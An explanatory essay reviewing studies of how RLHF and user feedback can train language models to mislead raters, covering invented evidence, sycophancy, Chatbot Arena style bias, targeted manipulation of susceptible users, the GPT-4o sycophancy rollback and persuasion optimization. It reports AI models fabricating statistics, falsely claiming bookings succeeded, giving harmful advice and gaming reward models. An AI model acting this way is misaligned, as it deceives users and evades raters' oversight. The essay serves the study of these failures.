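Raters who can't tell whether an answer is right can still judge how convincing it sounds. Training on their judgments could therefore make a model's mistakes harder to notice, which would be worse than no improvement. The best-known test of this found a large effect. A later check of its code found that, on one of its two tasks, the model had almost no way to earn a higher reward during training by being right.

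### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks and had people judge the answers from before and after training. In the reading task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

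For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program before deciding whether it worked.

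The raters were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
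|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues summarize the first and last rows as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

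After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of its reading answers, more than if they had guessed at random. The raters didn't put in less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on reading answers both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. But most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

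Those arguments had become more consistent, and the model's invented evidence had become more believable. In one case, it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason for accepting the wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the full set.

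### Why approval can rise without progress

The programming result is easy to understand because the reward resembled the raters' own method of checking. Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Forty are correct, and 18 of the 60 wrong ones pass a few easy tests. A rater who relies on easy tests will approve 58 programs. Training then changes 12 of the failing programs so that they pass the easy tests too:

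| What the 12 programs become | Correct programs | Approved programs | Wrong programs approved | Share of wrong programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 40 | 58 | 18 | 30% |
| All correct | 52 | 70 | 18 | 38% |
| Half correct, half still wrong | 46 | 70 | 24 | 44% |
| All still wrong | 40 | 70 | 30 | 50% |

The reward and the approval rate are the same in the last three rows, so neither can show whether the model has improved. The last row is close to what happened in the experiment.

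The second row shows that even the share of wrong programs that raters approve can mislead. It rises from 30% to 38% although the model has only improved, because training fixed the mistakes that were easiest to catch and left the subtle ones. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases they measured mean that wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing.

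### A judge that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copies of the trained model each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check whether the argument was true. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

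They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model and gave both the model and the judge the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

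Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. Even if they had, raters might have been misled less often. In the original study, raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. At those rates, they would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 from a model with 49% accuracy before training (51 × 0.467) and about 20 from a model with 72% accuracy after training (28 × 0.702).

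The task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point increase, had never seen the stories either, and they didn't rerun it. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit. A 384-token limit on the model's programs may also have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But the programming reward came from running the code, so the most serious flaw in the reading task doesn't apply. The programming result is the stronger of the two, though it shows what happens when a developer rewards two easy tests and ignores the other 32.

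According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic. They argued that human raters can't check long documents either, and that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full stories. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs, which don't include the story, but readers could easily miss this. The defense is reasonable for withholding text from the judge, since raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, but weaker for withholding it from the model, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide the text that contains them.

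One further run complicates the critics' explanation. Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but withheld the stories from the judge and shortened the model's copies again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories produced most of the improvement. However, the run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute all of the original reward hacking to the missing information, but this run suggests that the older model or its instructions also contributed. The run also doesn't show that the restricted setup is harmless, because a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance must be earning it with something other than correct answers.

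### When neither the model nor the judge can find the truth

The original setup withheld the truth from both the judge and the model. These are separate problems, and the experiments cover three of the four combinations:

| | Judge can tell whether the answer is right | Judge can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the full story | Accuracy rose to 72% | Not tested |
| Model has only the opening | Accuracy rose | Accuracy stayed near 50%, and wrong answers became more convincing |

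The lower left result comes from a second experiment, in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers. They presumably still gave it shortened stories. The model became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the reward models. The model's arguments often left raters unsure, since the training didn't reward persuasiveness.

The rewards explain the difference. If the judge can't see the story, a right answer and a wrong one get the same reward when their arguments are equally good, so training rewards the model for persuasion rather than accuracy.

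These experiments didn't test the combination in which the model has the information it needs but the judge can't check the answer. This is probably the most important case in practice, because models increasingly write long reports on material that raters have no time to read. Accuracy might rise even though the judge can't check the answer, since true answers may be easier to argue for when the model can quote real evidence.

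Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. They dispute only how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments in the usual way. The human study is still good evidence that a model can learn to fool careful people without anyone intending it to.

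### How a confident tone hides mistakes

A persuasive argument doesn't need invented statistics. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a smaller sample more carefully themselves:

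| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer with authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments would wrongly learn that the authoritative style is the most accurate.

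The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their percentages are rough, and they knew what the experiment was about. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But these limitations don't explain why crowdworkers noticed so few of the errors in confident answers. Part of the reason may be that crowdworkers worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

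When other crowdworkers gave the answers overall scores, they penalized refusals heavily but factual errors only a little. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't mean that raters were rewarding tone alone. Hosking and colleagues found some sign that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. But the models differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about RLHF's effect.

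Raters seem to react most strongly to faults they can see without looking anything up. For *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji used a language model to write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowdworkers, experts and other language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having judges score each quality separately made the language models' ratings more accurate, but it didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers may not have noticed the factual errors, in which case scoring accuracy separately wouldn't have helped them.

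*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language models used as judges also gave style priority over factual accuracy and safety, so replacing human raters with them doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Chatbot rankings with and without style

Chatbot Arena offers a way to estimate how much style matters to ordinary users. Its rankings come from the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each chatbot a strength s based on its wins and losses. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added style to the formula:

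log-odds(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + Σ γ · (difference in style)

The sum covers an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it has. Each γ measures how much its feature helps an answer win, so s now estimates how the chatbot would do if both answers had the same style. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so an extra 20 tokens matters when the other answer has 20 but hardly at all when it has 500.

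Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. Some chatbots' ranks changed considerably:

| Chatbot | Rank for all prompts | Rank after adjusting for style | Rank for hard prompts | Hard-prompt rank after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
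| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Two small, inexpensive models lost the most from the adjustment for style. On raw votes for hard prompts, GPT-4o mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus, but after the adjustment it ranked four places below. The top of the ranking hardly changed, which suggests that style can move a chatbot past close rivals but can't by itself make a weak one the best.

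The adjustment can also penalize useful explanations because, as LMSYS points out, writing out the steps of a solution makes an answer both longer and better. The votes can't show whether users mistook wrong answers for right ones, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

Voters also favored a cheerful tone in a 2025 follow-up by Arena, as the site is now called, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emojis lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The site's operators had already complained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta hadn't made clear this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, reports that some companies tested many versions in private and had more access to Arena's data, and that this made it easier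 to tune their models to its voters.

Arena's operators keep adjusting their ranking formula for voters' biases, much as the maintainers of a spam filter keep updating the filter. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), they found two more biases in May 2026, when they began counting votes from a new kind of comparison. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added both biases to its formula. But adjusting for the number of headings or emojis in an answer can't correct for votes it won because voters believed a false statement.

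### Spotting a fake review

Fake online reviews are the kind of spam most similar to a persuasive wrong answer. Readers can usually recognize an advertisement for pills as spam, but a fake hotel review has no obvious signs that it is fake.

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid online workers a dollar each to write 400 glowing reviews of Chicago hotels. They mixed these with 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor and asked three students to judge 160 of the total, half of them fake:

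| Judge | Accuracy | Fake reviews caught |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 61.9% | 36% |
| Second student | 56.9% | 19% |
| Third student | 53.1% | 36% |
| Majority vote of the three | 58.1% | 24% |

Only the first student did clearly better than guessing. All three tended to believe what they read, so a majority vote didn't help much, and it caught fewer fakes than the best student did alone. Developers who collect several ratings of each answer have the same problem.

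A program that counted words and phrases classified nearly 90% of the reviews correctly. It may have learned some differences between paid writers and TripAdvisor users that have nothing to do with honesty. Still, the text contained evidence that people missed, and the program found it because it was trained on the true labels. If Ott and colleagues had trained it on the students' opinions instead, it would have learned to classify most of the fakes as genuine. A reward model trained on the judgments of misled raters has the same problem.

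Language models have since made fake reviews harder to spot. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people distinguished real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, and that language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too trusting of negative ones, while the language models judged most reviews to be real and relied on superficial features such as length. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify purchases, since neither people nor language models can tell from the text which reviews are real.

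These readers had a harder job than most raters, who can look up some of the facts in an answer, so the results are most relevant to questions where a rater has nothing to check the answer against.

### Whether experts make better raters

A developer who hires experts to solve this problem should test them, because people who call themselves experts aren't always better. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" was singular or plural in a series of sentences. Crowdworkers who had described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students with relevant expertise. The self-described experts probably did no better than other crowdworkers because the recruitment website's question about "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

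Experts can't settle some questions, and on those, an ordinary rater's disagreement with an expert doesn't show that the rater was fooled. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgments about how empathic various messages were. They mostly agreed, but they differed often enough that the researchers decided not to treat their ratings as the truth.

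Rankings can also be called "expert" without using expert raters. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) introduced Arena's expert ranking in November of that year. The ranking uses the 5.5% of prompts that call for the most specialized reasoning. Arena doesn't select the voters for expertise, although people who ask such questions may know more about the subject than most.

Time may matter as much as expertise. Wen and colleagues' raters had relevant experience, and the researchers had dismissed the weakest candidates after a trial, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. Those who remained were still misled. In the reading task, though, they had only three minutes, and the researchers identified their errors by comparing their answers with the combined judgment of three to five people per question who had read the passage without a time limit.

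## What happens when models are trained on users' and audiences' reactions

Paid raters make mistakes, but they usually judge answers to other people's questions and have instructions on what to look for. When a developer trains a model on users' thumbs-up ratings, the users are judging answers meant to help or persuade them, and a good rating may only mean that the answer felt good. Clicks on search results have the same weakness, because they show which results attracted people, whether or not the pages were useful.

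Developers have good reasons to use these reactions anyway, since they cost nothing to collect and pleased users come back. But a model also knows more about its users than about its raters, so it can adapt to each user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score its answer, and can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

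### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with the best and worst ratings. Training then made answers like the best ones more likely and answers like the worst ones less likely. They continued until the ratings stopped rising, in four settings:

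| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking tickets | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
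| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained model answered that missing one dose wouldn't make much difference.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to give them. In a second, more informative experiment in the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users susceptible and gave the model notes about each user's character. The model learned to give harmful advice to the susceptible users and good advice to the rest. When a user described as independent confessed to losing his temper with his staff and his wife, the model praised him for recognizing the harm. It told an otherwise identical user described as gullible to assert his dominance.

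A small minority of susceptible users is enough for training to reward harmful answers, because the model can treat each user differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains g points with them and loses l points with everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful answer raises the average score only if 0.02g is more than 0.98l, so the gain has to be over 49 times the loss. If the model can tell them apart, it can give the harmful answer only to susceptible users, and any gain raises the average score.

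The pharmacy spammers that Kanich and colleagues studied also depended on a tiny minority of recipients, but they sent the same offer to everyone, including the many people who could report it. If a model behaves well with 98% of its users, those users have nothing to report.

Standard tests missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues ran the therapy models through public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, where a higher score is worse:

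| Therapy-style model | Sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Safety examples mixed into the training | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The model in the last row looked safer than the original, although the safety examples had done little to reduce its harmful advice to users.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging people from booking. It told one user that the subtitles at a film festival could be tiring. The new behavior was harder to detect than the old one. This change resembles the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues looked for with length penalties.

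Williams and colleagues' experiments involved no real users. They argue that their results still matter if even a small share of real people would reward such answers. That is plausible, but the experiments can't show how often real people would do so.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

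OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they can favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

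OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts at the company | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check because such trials measure thumbs-up ratings and preferences, the kind of reaction the new reward encouraged, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. The experts were uneasy for reasons that didn't depend on user reactions, but they couldn't quantify their unease.

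The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It has since committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

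The episode supports the first view, since users' approval went up as the answers got worse. It also shows the advantage of controlling both the judge and the model, because OpenAI rolled back the update within days. However, the change was conspicuous, and the product had 500 million weekly users. If the update had affected only a few susceptible people, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

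### Whether people like being flattered

More feedback from users wouldn't necessarily correct the problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) describes several recent studies of sycophancy in personal advice. In one, language models endorsed what users had done far more often than people did. Sycophantic answers made users surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Yet users rated the sycophantic models as better and trusted them more. In another study, warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic model but didn't reliably reduce its influence on them.

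People report spam because they don't want it, but a user who is told that a quarrel was all their partner's fault may be delighted with the answer, and the partner doesn't get to rate it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' remedy is to bring in the other people affected. A language model identifies them, then plays each of them and decides whether an answer would be acceptable from that person's point of view. Training favors answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes. The researchers tested this on stated plans to cause harm and on conflicts described on Reddit:

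| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sided with a user whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Cleared both people when each told their own side of a conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

On general requests for advice, the gap between the model's endorsement rate and that of human advisers also narrowed, from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points, which suggests that the model didn't get such results just by criticizing everybody. The same model played the people affected, so real partners and colleagues might have vetoed different answers.

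### When training increases agreement

Preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* what determines the direction. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. For the usual training objective, with r as the reward and β as the strength of the KL penalty, their result amounts to:

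odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(r/β) for agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) for corrections)

When training is light, the model moves toward whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. When training is heavy, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. For example, suppose the model agrees half the time and every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% get 0.5 and 10% are so charming that they get 3. Their average is 0.75, so corrections do better on average. Even so, the result depends on the KL penalty:

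| KL penalty (β) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

A developer who checks only average rewards, or who tests the model only after light training, would therefore miss the problem. Training amplifies the agreement already present, so it adds little in a model that is sure of its facts and rarely agrees before training. If the model had started out agreeing in only one of 1,000 answers, even the weakest of these penalties would leave agreement below 1%.

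Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user higher than correction. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they collected and scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. Agreeing answers got the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of questions.

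They then had a reward model pick the best of several answers from a language model. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had the higher average and reduced it on the others. So the same reward model made the answers more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person is likely to share any misconception in the prompt. If they are right, thumbs-up data is riskier than paid raters' comparisons. They haven't tested this, but it fits OpenAI's account.

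### Competing for customers, votes and likes

Advertisements and campaign messages are written to win over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. The audience compared two messages, and training made the model more likely to write the one that most members preferred.

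In the version below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims:

| Model and task | Comparisons won against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
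| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. Nine of their ten measures got worse, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where its posts became more popular and more accurate.

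The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract pairs results from different models. For elections, it reports Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share alongside Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

False claims were also probably too rare to explain most of the gains, though GPT-4o may have missed some exaggerations. The share of Qwen's posts that were false rose by 3.1 percentage points. If all of those extra posts had gone from winning half of their comparisons to winning every one, they would have added only about 1.6 points to its win rate, which rose by 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain.

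The sales results carried over to real people. Participants compared pitches from Llama before and after training, and in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) they chose the trained model's pitch as more likely to make them buy. This is close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience.

### Persuading real people

A much larger study found that language models' most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. Arguments packed with facts and evidence worked best, according to the London School of Economics, where Tappin works.

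This may happen because a model that has to keep supplying evidence runs out of facts it knows well and starts getting things wrong. The audience may respond to the amount of evidence without noticing which parts are false, which would make density of information a surface feature. The result doesn't mean that people found false claims more convincing than true ones.

The participants had also agreed to take part in a study. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that the effect outside such studies may be limited by how willing people are to have long political conversations with a chatbot.

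People are harder to mislead when they have money at stake and some knowledge of their own. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to talk them into one of two options. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the option the partner argued for:

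| Partner | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid person | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at arguing for wrong answers, but it was far more successful when it argued for right ones. It also became less persuasive over repeated questions, while the humans did not. If a model could choose which answer to argue for and was rewarded only for being believed, then based on these figures the reward would push it toward the right answer.

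A model that writes advertisements has to sell a particular product, just as a spammer does. It can improve its argument but can't switch to a better product, so the third view's main reason for optimism is weaker here.

Real reactions may also be harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained a Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, then on examples of persuasive writing. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. They tested each version's writing on a total of 835 Americans, including comparison groups. The persuasive examples increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, but the preference training added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The study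 used one small model and one set of pairs, so it doesn't rule out that training on real reactions can work, but it suggests that the large gains in simulations may not fully transfer to real readers.

### Rewarding persuasion and penalizing dishonesty

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on what reward design can change. The experiment turned 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into a game in which a model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror to convict. The prosecutor works from a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easy to identify. Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B, plays the juror and reports a probability of conviction after each turn.

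The researchers first rewarded two Qwen models almost entirely for raising that probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Before training, the smaller model raised the probability by 49 percentage points against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, and the larger one raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86. The models also used over 25% more misaligned strategies per game, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

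Honest methods also worked. Wei and colleagues compared 42 strategies across 8,800 games and found that logical argument was among those most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, along with false information, misrepresentation and pressure. The reward didn't depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training could favor whichever was easiest to find.

The researchers first tried explaining which strategies were acceptable and training the models on honest examples beforehand. Both helped at the start, but the models soon went back to misaligned strategies when the reward depended only on persuasion. Teaching the models to recognize invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they kept using about as many misaligned strategies as before.

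Changing the reward worked much better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy in a game, which is as much as the model would gain by raising the probability of conviction by 30 percentage points:

| Training | Persuasion, smaller model | Misaligned strategies, smaller model | Persuasion, larger model | Misaligned strategies, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for persuasion only | +76% | Over +25% | +132% | Over +25% |
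| Penalty and guidance | +27.3% | −56.7% | +26.0% | −55.3% |
| Penalty, guidance and honest examples from a stronger model | +31.0% | −72.1% | +48.5% | −60.5% |

With the penalty, the models became both more persuasive and more honest than they were before training. This is evidence against the pessimistic reading of the earlier experiments, that training on an audience's reactions must lead to deception. The penalty changes which method is rewarded most, much as the second check made corrections worth a writer's time. However, the penalized models gained much less persuasive power than the others, which a company competing for customers might not accept.

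The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The same language model identified misaligned strategies during training and in the final test, so the prosecutors could have learned tactics it fails to detect. That model also played the juror, and a real juror might be less impressed by a line such as "I urge you to update your belief", which one trained model used.

Wei and colleagues' penalty succeeded where Williams and colleagues' filters often failed, probably because its judge could check each claim against a list of evidence. A company selling headphones could have a judge check claims against the product's specifications. No such list exists for advice about a marriage or a bad habit, and a judge that reads only the conversation may lack facts the user left out.

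## Which spam defenses work for raters and reward models

Other spam defenses besides retraining might carry over to RLHF. Mail providers have also tried to detect when a filter is failing, hide its verdicts from senders, protect its training data and use evidence that is hard to fake. Researchers have tested versions of most of these defenses on language models, with mixed results.

### Disagreement as a warning

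Labels are expensive, so a filter's operator wants to know when new ones are needed. In *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009) looked for a warning sign that requires no labels. They trained several filters to recognize spam blogs, which combine copied text with links or advertisements. Each filter used a different kind of evidence, such as the words, the outgoing links or the formatting tags. If spammers change only the words, the word-based filter should start to give different results from the others.

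The researchers trained the filters on 1,400 blogs from 2005 and tested them on 1,500 from 2006. The filters for words and tags had agreed on 76% of the older blogs, but they agreed on only 69.5% of the newer ones. The researchers then checked agreement after every 100 blogs and retrained filters when a pair fell below 95% of its original level (72.2% for words and tags). With five filters combined, this rule gave the following results:

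| When to retrain | Accuracy | Number of retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.0% | 0 |
| When agreement falls, only the filter that disagrees most | 94.9% | 6.8 |
| When agreement falls, every filter in a weak pair | 95.0% | 17.6 |
| Every filter at every check | 95.1% | 65 |

The rule achieved nearly the full benefit with about a tenth of the retraining, using the filters' combined verdicts as labels. But the benefit was only two percentage points. The blogs from 2005 and 2006 also came from different sources, so spammers may not have caused the fall in agreement. Chinavle and colleagues warn that filters can agree and still be wrong.

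Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give direct evidence in *Helping or Herding?* that disagreement also increases in RLHF. They trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, identical except for random choices made during training. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But as a policy trained against one of them, they differed more and more in which of the policy's summaries they scored highest.

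The researchers also combined five reward models into an ensemble, which is harder to exploit than a single model if the five make different mistakes. When a single reward model chose the best of several summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 90% for the most varied ensemble. But the ensemble didn't prevent habits that all five models rewarded. Lists made up only about 8% of the answers in one set of comparisons, but about half of the policy's answers after training. In another task, summaries doubled in length.

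Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent judges an ensemble is worth:

effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, eight are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

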